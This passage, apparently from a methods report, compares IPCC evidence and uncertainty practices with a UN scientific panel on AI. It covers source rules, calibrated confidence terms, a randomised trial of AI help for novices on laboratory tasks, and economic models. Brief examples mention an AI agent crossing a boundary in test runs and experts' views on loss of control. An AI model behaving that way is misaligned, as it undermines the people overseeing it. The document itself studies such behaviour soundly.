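The IPCC admitted the error in January 2010. PBS's *Review Puts U.N. Climate Panel on the Hot Seat* (2010) describes how the admission brought closer scrutiny of the panel's science. In March the UN Secretary-General and the IPCC's chair asked the InterAcademy Council, an umbrella body for the world's science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. According to BBC's *Climate panel agrees 'milestone' reforms, defers others*, the reviewers also criticised the 2007 assessment for giving too much weight to studies that projected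 rapidly falling crop yields in Africa. Unlike the error admitted in January, this one involved studies that existed.

Some people wanted the IPCC to ban grey literature, according to Zee News. A ban would have prevented the glacier error, but so would following the IPCC's existing rule. An older version of the procedures, which the IPCC (2018) has kept online, required each chapter team to check the quality of every source that had not been peer reviewed. A team that traced WWF's reference would have found a magazine article. Authors also had to name one or two people who could answer questions about each such source, and the reference list had to state that it was unpublished.

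The reviewers recommended keeping grey literature, with better guidance on how to evaluate it, a list of unacceptable types and clear labels in the reports. At Busan in October 2010, governments in the IPCC (2010) agreed to implement several of the recommendations immediately. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 11–14 October 2010* (2010) lists decisions on grey literature, uncertainty and past errors among the results. The IPCC (2011) adopted its revised procedures in Kampala in November 2011.

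The revised text lists unacceptable types of source but no longer requires the label. All sources now go into one reference list, so a reader has to look up each entry to learn whether anyone reviewed it. That seems a step backwards, even though the label would put a careful government study in the same category as a campaign leaflet.

The IPCC also adopted a protocol for correcting errors. It covers only mistakes that authors could have avoided with the information available at the time, not new research or differences of opinion. If the chapter's authors agree there was a mistake, they draft a correction. If they disagree, the case goes to a small review group and then, if necessary, to a committee of at least three outsiders. The deadlines for a disputed case add up to about eight months. An AI body that publishes every year would need a faster protocol, or the correction might appear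 after the next edition.

### Indigenous and local knowledge

Source rules most disadvantage people who do not publish. Inuit hunters know from observation and from their elders how the sea ice near them has changed, and they pass on much of this knowledge by talking. If an IPCC author phoned a hunter for this information, the call would probably count as a personal communication.

In the chapter after Petersen's, Bianca van Bavel and colleagues explain what can go wrong when such knowledge has to be published in a journal before an assessment can use it. Very little of it is published that way, and what does appear is easy to misread outside its setting. For that reason, one reviewer of an IPCC report wanted the knowledge holders to confirm how authors had used it. Communities may also lose control of their knowledge, despite their right to keep it under the UN Declaration on the Rights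 of Indigenous Peoples. They also have their own ways of checking what somebody claims to know, which are not part of peer review.

IPCC reports have included more Indigenous content over the past three cycles, but according to van Bavel and colleagues, the IPCC still has no established procedure for handling it. The Inuit Circumpolar Council has tried most of the available ways to take part, including reviewing drafts, contributing text to two reports and sitting in Canada's delegation. In 2020 it became the first Indigenous organisation to gain observer status. Its contributors struggled with word limits and the restriction to peer-reviewed sources, and often had no funding for the work.

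IPBES asks the knowledge holders directly. For its assessment of pollinators, it brought them together with authors at a workshop in Panama in December 2014. UNESCO published the proceedings, which the authors could then cite. In 2017 the member governments adopted a general approach that includes workshops at several stages of an assessment and requires the consent of the people concerned.

There are good arguments for the journal requirement too. The IPCC says it aims to keep its use of literature open and transparent, and readers can look up an article but not a conversation. Assessors who accept a hunter's testimony will also find it hard to refuse testimony from an oil company engineer who has decades of experience and, like the hunter, has published nothing. After the glacier affair, the IPCC had good reason to prefer sources that its critics could check.

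However, these arguments support a public record more than they support a journal article. The Panama proceedings are such a record, and readers can see who said what and in what setting. Assessors could ask the engineer for the same, with a declaration of who employs him. The main drawback is that organising workshops and obtaining proper consent take months.

AI assessment has a similar problem. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that machine translation into or out of Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia speak, has mistranslated "smallpox" as "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" as "intravenous insecticides". A nurse who speaks Tigrinya could have spotted these errors on her first day using the software. The Panel could cite them because researchers had written them up for a computing conference, but there are probably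 similar errors in other languages that nobody has written up.

### What the UN Panel cites

An earlier count sorted the preliminary report's references by discipline, but they can also be sorted by type of publication. Taking every fourth of the 386 references, starting with number 4, gives a sample of 96.

| Publication type | Entries | Share of the 96 |
|---|---|---|
| Journal article | 34 | 35% |
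| Preprint or working paper | 14 | 15% |
| Report or page by an institute, charity or foundation | 14 | 15% |
| Government or international body | 13 | 14% |
| Company or consultancy | 8 | 8% |
| Conference or workshop paper | 7 | 7% |
| Press or magazine | 4 | 4% |
| Book chapter, or no venue given | 2 | 2% |

The share for journals could be off by about nine percentage points either way. Two of the list's repeated articles also appear twice in the sample.

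Journals and conferences together account for 43% of the entries. The peer-reviewed share is slightly lower, because three of the journal entries are in American law reviews. This is not alarming in itself, since the journal share is almost the same as in the IPCC's 2001 mitigation report, which also had to cover what companies and governments were doing.

The IPCC's ban on blogs would cause more trouble. The sample includes a blog post by Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. The Panel's members cite it for a jump in security fixes, from 20–30 a month in 2025 to 423 in April 2026, after Mozilla began using advanced AI models to look for flaws. Mozilla keeps the records, so there is no better source for the count. The post is weaker evidence of how much of the jump the AI caused, since Mozilla may also have assigned more engineers to the work.

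A ban would also have delayed use of METR's study of how quickly AI systems are learning to do longer tasks. METR published it on its website in March 2025, and the Panel lists both that post and a paper in conference proceedings dated 2026. But claims sometimes change during review. The Panel cites a 2024 working paper called *Generative AI can harm learning* and the 2025 journal version, whose title begins *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* and adds that the evidence comes from high school mathematics. An author who used only the first version could easily have told education ministers something broader than the study supports.

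Sorting by venue understates the AI companies' share of the sample. Four of the 14 preprints and working papers come from researchers at these companies, and counting them raises the share from 8% to about 13%. The January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report addresses this by putting an asterisk beside a reference if an AI company published it, or if it is a preprint and at least half of its authors work for AI companies. The UN Panel's list has no such marks, but an assistant could add them in a day or two.

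Somebody should also check that each reference supports the sentence it follows. In the passage on mental health, the Panel's members state that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved several AI-based assistants and that over half of American psychologists use them. They cite an American Psychiatric Association web page for the approvals and a Food and Drug Administration document for the psychologists' use, so the two references are probably swapped. This is a much smaller error than the glacier date, but the same check would catch both.

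### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers can decide now, without enough scientific grounding, or wait for better evidence and perhaps find that it is too late to intervene. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI calls this an "evidence dilemma", an idea it credits to the 2026 International AI Safety Report. The Safety Report's first full edition had already warned that measures based on thin evidence may turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary.

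The rules about which sources count as evidence affect how hard the dilemma is. A strict rule makes each conclusion more reliable but delays it, and the delay is longest in fields that work slowly. An AI assessment written in 2026 using only journal articles would mostly describe the systems of 2024.

Assessors cannot resolve the dilemma for a government, because the answer depends on how bad a mistake in either direction would be. A rule that companies must report serious incidents is cheap and easy to repeal, so a minister might reasonably adopt it after a few well-documented cases, but would want much more evidence before banning a product that millions of people use. Assessors can help by stating what kind of study would settle the question and roughly when its results could arrive. If a two-year trial would settle it, the minister knows what waiting would gain, but waiting is only useful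 if someone has planned the trial.

The dilemma can also become an excuse. Someone who already wants a particular law can cite any gap in the evidence as a reason to act now, and a company that opposes the law can cite the same gap as a reason to wait. Both are harder to do when the assessment specifies what evidence is missing.

### One claim about AI companions

AI companions are chatbots that act as a friend or romantic partner. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI sees real benefits in them, but also risks of dependency and manipulation. Take one claim about harm, that using a companion makes people withdraw from other people. Four kinds of study could each say something about it:

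| Study | What it can establish | What it cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Whether a companion changes the average time that participants spend with others | Rare harms, effects over years, effects on people whom it would be unethical to enrol |
| Survey | How many people use companions, and whether heavy users see friends less | Which came first, the companion or the isolation |
| Clinical case reports | That particular patients withdrew after heavy use, and in what circumstances | How often this happens, or whether the companion caused it |
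| Interview study | What withdrawal means to users, and how they think it came about | How many users have the same experience |

Suppose researchers give an AI companion to half of 2,000 lonely adults for eight weeks and find no difference in how much time the two groups spend with friends. That is good evidence against a large average effect over eight weeks. But the average effect would also be zero if a fifth of the users spent five fewer hours a week with friends and another fifth spent five more.

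The trial could easily miss severe harm as well. If one user in 10,000 has a breakdown because of the companion, there is about a 90% chance that none of the 1,000 users in the trial will. Among 50 million users, the same rate would mean 5,000 people having breakdowns. A trial with no breakdowns among 1,000 users can rule out only rates above roughly three in 1,000. Doctors who publish case reports may be the first to see such a harm, but twenty reports suggest a much higher rate if 20,000 people use the product than if 20 million do.

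A survey might find that the heaviest users of AI companions have the fewest friends. That would fit the claim that companions displace friendships, but it would also fit the reverse, that people without friends turn to companions. Surveying the same people again a year later would help somewhat. Interviews with users might reveal that each explanation is true of different people, and that a third group uses companions to rehearse difficult conversations with real friends. Researchers probably wouldn't think to ask about that third use in a survey without talking to users first.

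An assessment that used all four could state that companions probably do not isolate the average adult in the short term, but that some people have become badly withdrawn and nobody knows how many. If its rules had admitted only the trial, it would have left out the last two points.

The Panel's members also write that chatbots can reduce loneliness in the short term about as much as human contact does. Only an experiment can establish that. Judging by their titles, none of the four works they cite is a trial, though one is a systematic review that may summarise some trials. The statement may well be correct, but a psychologist would have cited the experiments. The members also report harmful responses in 9% of interactions, a figure that measures what chatbots wrote, not how many people were harmed.

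### Judging a source by the question

The alternative to a fixed ranking of publications is to ask whether a source is fit for the particular question. A chapter team could do this in four steps:

1. Write the claim in one sentence, and decide whether it is about something that happened, how often it happens, what causes it, how people experience it, or what the law requires.
2. Ask somebody from the relevant field which kind of study or document could support such a claim.
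3. Judge the source by that field's standards, and follow its references back to whoever made the observation.
4. Record in a line or two who paid for the work, who could see the data, and which claim the source may support.

For the material that AI assessors use most, this leads to fairly simple rules:

- Peer-reviewed articles still come first if they answer the question. Papers from the main computing conferences count as peer-reviewed.
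- Preprints need a reader from outside the group that wrote them, and the authors should look for a newer version before the final draft.
- Company documents are good evidence of what a company did or found. A main conclusion about how safe its product is should also have support from somebody else.
- News stories can show that an event took place, but seldom why.
- Statutes and judgments show what the law is. A lawsuit shows only what somebody alleges.
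- Testimony from users, workers or communities needs their consent and a record that others can read.

Judging evidence by the question it answers could let weak studies in. An author who is fond of a case report can find a question it answers, and readers may forget the caveat attached to it. A rule that admits only journal articles leaves less room for favouritism, and an outsider can check in minutes whether authors followed it.

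The objection is partly right, but a journals-only rule lets in weak evidence too. Peer reviewers seldom see the raw data, and a good article can be cited on a question it doesn't address. Judging sources by fitness would also have kept out the glacier date. The date was a physical prediction, so a glaciologist would have asked for measurements or a model, and following step 3 would have led her to the magazine.

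The more serious problem is that the IPCC already required its authors to check their sources in 2007, but they didn't. Volunteers who are short of time will skip a check that nobody else can see. The notes from step 4 should therefore go to reviewers with the draft. At twenty minutes per reference, checking the UN Panel's 386 references would take about 130 hours, or a little over three hours for each member. The secretariat could then recheck one reference in ten, and every reference behind a main finding.

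## Stating confidence in terms every field can use

Authors have to tell readers how sure they are, and disciplines do this differently. A statistician gives an interval, a lawyer writes that a claim is arguable, and an anthropologist may describe what she saw and leave the rating to the reader. If every chapter followed its own discipline's habits, a minister could not compare a "probable" claim about wages with a "probable" claim about pathogens. The usual remedy is calibrated language, a fixed set of terms for degrees of confidence or probability that have the same meaning throughout a report.

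### The IPCC's two scales

The IPCC's scheme dates from 2010. The co-chairs of the three working groups called a meeting at Stanford that July because they wanted the groups to distinguish the scales better and apply them consistently (IPCC, *Annex A*, 2010). The resulting *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gives authors two measures.

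Confidence is a judgement, in words, of whether a finding is valid. A chapter team rates the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Theory, data, models, expert judgement and an understanding of the mechanism all count as evidence. The team also rates the degree of agreement as low, medium or high. It then uses the two ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from very low to very high.

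There is no formula for that last step, so two teams with the same ratings can choose different levels. Authors must include a "traceable account" in the chapter that explains how they judged the evidence and agreement. For the 2035 glacier date, they would have had no supporting evidence to describe.

The instructions are also incomplete. Three levels of evidence and three of agreement make nine combinations, but Mastrandrea and colleagues explain what to do with only six. They don't cover medium evidence with medium agreement, medium evidence with low agreement, or limited evidence with medium agreement. Much AI research probably belongs in one of those three.

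Likelihood words stand for ranges of probability:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Extremely likely (optional) | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| More likely than not (optional) | above 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Extremely unlikely (optional) | 0–5% |
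| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap, so an outcome with a probability of 95% is "likely" as well as "very likely", and a reader who sees "likely" cannot conclude that the chance is below 90%. The boundaries are meant to be fuzzy. Mastrandrea and colleagues would rather a team gave the actual numbers if it has enough information. They also warn against writing "about as likely as not" when a team doesn't know. A team with no idea whether AI will reduce employment in Kenya, for example, has no grounds for putting the chance between 33% and 66%.

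They advise each team member to write down an estimate before the discussion starts, because groups tend to converge on the first view stated and then become overconfident in it. They also warn that teams stay too close to the figures in the previous report, which is a particular danger for an annual report on systems that change within months.

### Which scale fits which question

Which scale to use depends on how much the assessors know about what they are describing. Mastrandrea and colleagues distinguish six cases. The AI examples below were added for this report, and a specialist might assign some of them to different cases.

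| What the authors know | What they should state | A possible AI example |
|---|---|---|
| The thing is ambiguous, or nobody can measure it well | Evidence and agreement only | Whether chatbots weaken a society's shared sense of reality |
| The direction of a change, but not its size | Confidence, if possible | Whether AI makes convincing fake video cheaper |
| The order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible | How many people ask chatbots for mental health advice |
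| A range | Likelihood of that range, or else confidence | AI's effect on productivity over ten years |
| The probability of an event or a range | Likelihood | How often an agent breaks a rule in a defined test |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution, or points on it | How much a tool changed the success rate in a large trial |

Authors need something to calculate a likelihood from, such as repeated measurements, many runs of a model or a formal survey of experts. Plenty of good research provides none of these. Suppose a lawyer has read every judgment on computer intrusion in a country and found that the courts always required a person to have intended the break-in. She has robust evidence with high agreement, and can state with very high confidence what the courts have required so far. But she has no sample from which to calculate the chance that the next court will excuse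 a developer whose AI agent acted without instructions, so she would have to invent any percentage the editors required.

For fields such as history, confidence is the only scale that works, and it is a respectable one. Readers may take an economist's "likely" to be more scientific than a historian's "high confidence", though the historian may well have the stronger case.

Agreement is also easy to misjudge when most of the authors have the same training. If 30 computer scientists agree that AI is destroying entry-level jobs, a minister learns little from that, because the relevant experts are labour economists, whose American and Danish results conflict. The team should rate agreement among researchers who know how to study the question.

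Two other instructions suit AI unusually well. Authors should reserve findings of "low" and "very low" confidence for matters of major concern, and explain why they are reporting them. A panel can therefore include a serious risk without pretending to know much about it. When one finding depends on another, authors should rate the two separately. They might have low confidence that a novice could produce a dangerous pathogen, but very high confidence that a highly transmissible one would spread once released. A single rating for the whole chain would hide their confidence in the second finding.

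### Three working groups, three habits

Before the 2010 note, the working groups expressed uncertainty in different ways. In the 2007 assessment, the physical-science group mostly used likelihood. The impacts group mostly used confidence, which was then defined numerically, so "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The mitigation group reported only evidence and agreement. A minister who read all three reports therefore had to follow three systems, two of which used different words for probabilities.

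In 2010, the InterAcademy Council's reviewers criticised the impacts group for stating high confidence in some findings that had little evidence or were too vague to be proved wrong. Mastrandrea and colleagues removed the numbers from the confidence scale and told authors not to interpret confidence as a probability.

Physical scientists still use likelihood far more often than the other two groups, partly for good reasons. They can run a climate model many times and count the results, while an economist writing about a carbon tax has to allow for what governments will decide. Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* reports two other complaints, that the scheme was applied inconsistently in the 2013–14 assessment and that the differences between its scales remain unclear. The IPCC had not revised the scheme when he wrote, and no newer version seems to have appeared.

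Confidence ratings also tend to depend on who makes them. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, a 2026 preprint, reports that authors find the scheme hard to apply and often base their ratings on expert judgement instead of a process that others could repeat. For studies of past policies, it proposes basing the rating on a systematic review, meaning a search for all relevant studies by stated rules. This could work for AI laws in a few years, but there are currently too few evaluations to review.

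### What readers take the words to mean

Readers may not understand a word the way a guidance note defines it. David Budescu, a psychologist at Fordham University, and his colleagues have tested this by showing people sentences from IPCC reports and asking what probability the authors had in mind. Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014) describes the samples: students and other members of one university community in 2009, a nationally representative group of Americans in 2012, and then an international group. The international study covered more than 10,000 people in 24 countries, according to Verma, Howgego and Padma.

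People everywhere interpret the terms as closer to the middle of the scale than intended, so they underestimate high probabilities and overestimate low ones. Mother Jones gives 41% as the public's average reading of "very unlikely", which to the IPCC means less than 10%. A minister who read the term that way in a report on AI and multiplied 41% by the expected damage would get a figure at least four times too high.

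Readers understand probability terms better when the numbers are printed beside them. According to FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, 27% of people in the international study interpreted the terms as the IPCC intended, and 40% did so when they also saw the numbers. The gain was largest for the most extreme terms, where the share of correct readings doubled, Fordham Now reports. The numbers should be in the sentence itself, because in the 2009 experiment by Budescu's team, putting the range next to each term worked better than letting participants consult the IPCC's table whenever they liked.

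These experiments tested the general public, and officials who read assessments for a living may do better. But 40% is still a poor result, and an official briefing a minister on a report will often leave out the table. The words can also affect trust. *How the UN’s language around climate change risks is ‘eroding’ public trust* (2025) describes a University of Essex survey of more than 4,000 people in the UK, in which some of the IPCC's terms led readers to think scientists were divided or a prediction was implausible.

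An AI assessment could adopt the better format with almost no extra effort by writing "very unlikely (less than 10%)" every time. For risks to life, it could also follow Mastrandrea and colleagues in stating both the chance of dying and the chance of surviving, because a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving.

### Do the two scales fit together?

In 2013 the IPCC's physical-science group wrote, with "medium confidence", that 1983–2012 was "likely" the warmest 30-year period in the Northern Hemisphere for 1,400 years. "Likely" here means a probability of at least 66%. Some philosophers doubt that combining the two terms means anything definite. If the probability already takes account of everything the group knows, including the weaknesses of its data, "medium confidence" adds nothing. If it leaves those weaknesses out, readers should not act on that probability as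 it stands, and nobody has said how to correct it. Readers also cannot tell whether a "likely" finding with high confidence is better supported than a "very likely" finding with low confidence.

*Treatment of uncertainties in the IPCC* (Jebeile and Drouet, 2014) traces the difficulty to authors having to combine different kinds of uncertainty. Even the likelihoods mix two kinds of probability. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) points out that IPCC authors calculate some with frequentist statistics, which treat a probability as how often something would happen in repeated trials, and others with Bayesian statistics, which treat it as a degree of belief. The same likelihood term can therefore refer to either kind of probability.

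The problem gets worse when a harm depends on a causal chain. Suppose a harm requires two independent events, each with a probability of 66%, the lowest that counts as "likely". The chance of both is 0.66 × 0.66, or about 44%, which is only "about as likely as not". With six independent events at 90% each, the chance of all six is about 53%. Confidence levels can't be multiplied this way. If an author team has high confidence in every link between a chatbot and an outbreak, the scale has no rule for working out how much confidence to have in the whole chain.

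The simplest reply is that the IPCC's guidance mostly avoids combining a likelihood with a confidence level. Mastrandrea and colleagues expect authors to give one or the other in most cases, and to give the probability of an event only when confidence in it is high or very high. By that standard, the 2013 statement broke the rules, and the fault lies with the people who applied the scheme.

A second reply is that the scales measure different things. A gambler who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and one who has never seen it may both put the chance of heads at 50%, but a run of eight heads should change the second gambler's estimate much more than the first's. A government can use the confidence rating to judge how easily new research could change the probability. In 2017 the philosophers Richard Bradley, Casey Helgeson and Brian Hill proposed making this explicit by having authors give both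 a narrow range with lower confidence and a wider range with higher confidence. A government would use the wider range when more was at stake.

Dethier more modestly proposes reading a likelihood as a score for how well the evidence fits a claim according to some method. Confidence could then express how much the authors trust the method. This makes the two scales compatible, but a finance ministry can't multiply such a score by the cost of a disaster, as it could with a real probability.

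The second reply is the most convincing, though it justifies only using two scales, not putting both in one bracket. An AI assessment could use a separate sentence for each scale, which most readers would understand without a table: "The agent crossed a boundary in 8% of test runs. We have low confidence that it would do so as often in ordinary use, because the testers had switched off some safeguards."

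### How the two AI assessments state confidence

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses no fixed scale for confidence in its preliminary report. It relies on ordinary words such as "may", "can" and "could", and the strength of a claim sometimes changes between sections. For example, in the summary, AI "may have reduced" the work of screening scientific literature by about 60% in some settings, while in a later chapter it "can cut" that work by the same amount.

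The passages on elections differ more seriously. In one of the report's main findings, the members write of documented cases in which AI-generated deepfakes "heavily influenced" elections. In a box fifteen pages later, they write that some experts link recent cases to AI-enabled interference and others dispute the link. A political scientist would have noticed that the first passage makes a causal claim about how people voted, which is very hard to prove. The members would probably have noticed this too if they had needed to rate both passages on one scale.

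Even the members' statement of their own agreement is unclear. They affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings", where "unilateral" was presumably meant to be "unanimous". They don't say how many members disagreed or on which points.

The Panel does better where its sources have numbers. It gives forecasts of AI's economic effect that range from under 1% of extra productivity over ten years to a tenfold rise in output under full automation. A footnote reports a more useful finding that belonged in the main text. When economists, AI researchers and other forecasters in a large survey assumed the same pace of AI progress, most of their disagreement remained, because they disagreed about how labour markets would absorb the technology.

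The 2026 International AI Safety Report appears to have no fixed scale either. Bengio and colleagues describe the strength of the evidence in prose and discuss gaps in the evidence risk by risk. Prose can carry more detail than a label, but it makes disagreements hard to measure. In the January 2025 edition, for example, they reported that some experts considered loss of control implausible, some considered it likely, and others considered it a modest risk that deserved attention because of its potential severity. Without numbers, two experts who both put the chance at 5% could be counted in different groups.

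Bengio and colleagues use the phrase "could not rule out" to report what AI companies concluded about biological weapons. Such a phrase is also ambiguous, because someone who cannot rule out an event may put its probability at 1% or at 60%.

A fixed scale has drawbacks. Authors can spend hours arguing over a label, and a label can make a guess look like a measurement. The Panel was also short of time, but rating just its eight main findings would have taken the members perhaps a day. With a "low agreement" label, they could have kept findings that lacked a broad consensus instead of dropping them, and shown readers where the dispute was. That would have partly answered the complaint from Tucker and colleagues about smoothed-over disagreements.

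### Rating a trial of novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI models help novices with laboratory tasks. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with very little laboratory experience and gave them eight weeks to attempt five tasks that stand in for parts of the work of making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 people to have AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

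The main measure, registered in advance, was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) did so. The team later pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplied success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect might be anywhere from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. Under the model, the probability that AI helped at all was 85.5%.

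An assessment could fairly summarise this as follows:

> In a randomised trial with 153 novices, access to mid-2025 AI models made no detectable difference to how many completed a core sequence of laboratory tasks (5.2% with AI, 6.6% without). So few people completed it that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the completion rate. A later analysis suggests that AI raised success on single tasks to about 1.4 times the rate without it (95% range 0.74 to 2.62; limited evidence, medium agreement). The trial did not show what newer models can do, or whether a novice could carry out a whole project.

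The evidence is limited because this is one trial, and earlier hands-on studies were brief, had ten participants or fewer, or both. Agreement is medium because the results are somewhat inconsistent. People with AI got further at 21 of the 22 stages that Hong and colleagues tracked, but not to the end of the core sequence. Leading models outperform experts in written tests, so one would expect a larger effect. The IPCC's guidance doesn't cover limited evidence with medium agreement, so the statement gives the two ratings and no confidence level. A probability of 85.5% would count as "likely", but assessors should hardly have high confidence in a figure from a single analysis that wasn't planned in advance.

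People on either side of the argument could easily overstate the result. One side might write, "A trial has shown that AI does not help novices with dangerous biology." But the trial only failed to detect a difference, which does not show that there is none. The other side might write, "AI makes novices 40% more likely to succeed in making a virus," which presents an uncertain estimate for a single task as a fact about the whole project.

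The UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI comes closer to the second version. Its members write that "studies show" AI lowers the expertise needed for bioengineered agents, but they cite no study there. They may have had other evidence in mind, such as the written tests, and they added a caveat about the extent of the risk. Still, "show" is too strong a word for what the largest public trial found.

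A microbiologist would ask what the tasks leave out. Hong and colleagues gave participants a fully equipped laboratory and did not test whether they could obtain materials or set up a laboratory themselves. They also simplified some of the tasks and did not require participants to join the steps into one continuous project. In one task the models often gave wrong answers that a novice could not catch, though a trained biologist might have. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, as anyone who has taught hands-on skills would expect. The microbiologist would therefore add that completing these tasks falls well short of making a weapon, and that an expert with the same models might benefit more than a novice.

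A statistician would start with the number of people who finished, which was four with AI and five without. If two more people with AI had finished, that group would have been ahead. The team had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. The actual rates were much lower, so the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. She would also be wary of the one task with a statistically significant result, where 79.7% of regular attenders succeeded with AI and 62.5% without. The team tested four tasks separately, and with four independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, there is about a 19% chance that at least one will look significant by luck. Finally, she would warn against cubing 1.42 to get an almost threefold effect on the core sequence, because success on one task is related to success on the next. The model's estimate for the sequence is 1.32.

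A security analyst would ask whether the participants resemble likely attackers. Most were undergraduates paid by the hour, who worked four hours a day and could not message anyone for help. The trial could understate the risk, because a determined group could take longer than eight weeks, share the work and learn to question the models better. It could also overstate the risk, because participants used models without the safety classifiers that companies use to block dangerous requests, and they did not have to hide what they were doing. The analyst would also record that the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on the advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate, and the analyst would want that warning in the same paragraph as the 5.2%.

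## Using models, scenarios and expert judgement where data are missing

The trial measured how far novices got in a laboratory with the AI models of mid-2025. No trial can measure how many people will attempt an attack in 2030, or what AI models will be able to do by then, but a health ministry that has to plan for 2030 still needs estimates. Climate assessors have the same problem with emissions in 2080. They use models that combine several fields, give every field the same scenarios to study, and question experts under a formal procedure.

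### Integrated assessment models

An integrated assessment model joins the economy, energy and the climate in one calculation. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes DICE, which the economist William Nordhaus developed, as the most popular. In outline, it works as a loop:

1. The economy produces goods and emits carbon dioxide in doing so.
2. The gas builds up in the air and warms the planet.
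3. The warming damages the economy, which then produces less.
4. The software looks for the level of spending on emission cuts that leaves people best off over the whole period.

The larger models behind the IPCC's mitigation reports mostly leave out the damage caused by climate change. Modellers set a temperature limit, and the software finds the cheapest mix of power stations, vehicles and land use that stays within it.

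To build a model like DICE, researchers in different fields have to give each other numbers the model can use. Somebody has to choose a discount rate, which sets how much less a future loss counts than a present one. At 1% a year, $1,000 of damage a century from now counts as about $370 today, and at 5% it counts as less than $8. The rate partly expresses how much people now alive should care about people not yet born, so philosophers have a lot to say about it. But the model can't run without a specific rate, so a philosopher who thinks no single rate is defensible can't provide the input it requires.

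### The models' place in the IPCC's reports

In *Past peak prominence*, Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam (2024) measured how far the IPCC's six mitigation reports rely on integrated assessment modelling. They went through all 33,585 references and traced the sources behind 2,108 statements in the Summaries for Policymakers. The modelling was influential in every report. It supplied 10.2% of the references on average, and its share of the references was three to eight times its share of the mitigation literature.

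Modelling carried even more weight in the summaries. Since the third assessment, chapters that took over a fifth of their references from modellers have made up 14.4% of the reports but 28.8% of the summaries. The paper's highlights give this over-representation as 200%, but the figures in the text show a doubling, which is 100% more. The measure is indirect, because a summary can cite such a chapter for something other than a model result. But the 2025 study that traced the IPCC's policy statements found the same doubling, starting from a higher multiple.

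On average, twelve researchers wrote or co-wrote more than half of the modelling research in each report, though the number had risen to 23 by the latest report. Most of the modellers were men, most worked on one of four models, and more than half were in the United States, Germany or the Netherlands. In the last two assessments, over three-quarters of the leading group were also IPCC authors, so they helped to assess their own field. Gusheva and colleagues acknowledge that their counts are too high, because they treated everything a modeller published as modelling research.

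They suggest several possible reasons for the models' success. No other field had summarised its results so systematically in a form that policymakers could use. The chapters that rely on models come early in the reports, where governments have more time to negotiate the wording. Governments also accept the results more easily because they are global and single out no country. Although a count of references cannot show it, all of this may have given too much prominence to carbon prices, the only explicit policy in the models, and to burning plants for energy and storing the carbon underground.

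The models accounted for more than a tenth of the references in over 60% of chapters in the 2014 report, but in only 20% of chapters in the 2022 report. Gusheva and colleagues think this is most likely because modelling now makes up a smaller share of the literature on mitigation. They welcome the change but see a drawback, because the models also gave different chapters sources in common. A shared model in an AI assessment would likewise connect the fields that can supply its inputs, but researchers in other fields would need space alongside the results to explain what the model leaves out.

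### An integrated model for AI

The research institute Epoch AI has built such a model, *GATE* (2025), for the economics of AI. It has three parts. The first turns investment in chips, data centres and research into computing power, adjusted for better algorithms. The second turns that computing power into the share of work tasks that AI can do. The third turns automation into economic output, some of which goes into further AI investment, and the loop starts again. Users can vary the assumptions on a website and see how the results change.

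*GATE* makes some disagreements between economists and machine-learning researchers easier to settle, or at least to trace to their source. If one expects rapid growth and the other doesn't, they can find the model setting on which they differ. But the model combines only two fields and simplifies matters that others study. For example, it assumes that workers who lose a task to AI either all move smoothly to other tasks or all leave the labour force for good. This leaves out the outcomes in between, and a sociologist would want to know which workers those affect.

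Epoch AI also notes that *GATE* has a fixed set of tasks, so AI never creates new kinds of work, and that it leaves out the quality of training data and any productivity growth that doesn't come from AI. The UN Panel gave new work as one of the main reasons for the gap between economic forecasts. An assessment could still use *GATE*, preferably alongside another group's model in which new jobs can appear.

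### Where the climate analogy fails

The climate half of an integrated assessment model is based on physics. Each extra trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide warms the planet by roughly 0.45°C. Scientists disagree about the exact figure, but a modeller could not leave the warming out, and anyone can check the climate half against more than a century of temperature records.

Researchers have no agreed physical laws from which to project AI's development. The closest equivalent is scaling laws, regularities in how a model's prediction errors fall as developers use more computing power and data. These have held over a wide range, but they describe errors in predicting text, so an economist cannot read from them which jobs a company will cut, nor a microbiologist whether a novice will succeed. In *GATE*, users can set how much computing power full automation would take. No one has measured this,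 so two users could choose defensible values that differ by a factor of a thousand, and their forecasts would differ mainly for that reason.

The economic half of a climate model, like a model of AI risk, has no physical laws to rely on. Climate modellers cannot predict what a government will do about coal in 2050, but physicists can estimate fairly well how the emissions from each possible decision would affect the climate. Even if AI assessors could resolve the uncertainty about capabilities, they would still be uncertain about how people would use them. Results from models of AI risk are therefore best reported as "if" statements, with the main assumption in the same sentence as the number.

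### Shared scenarios

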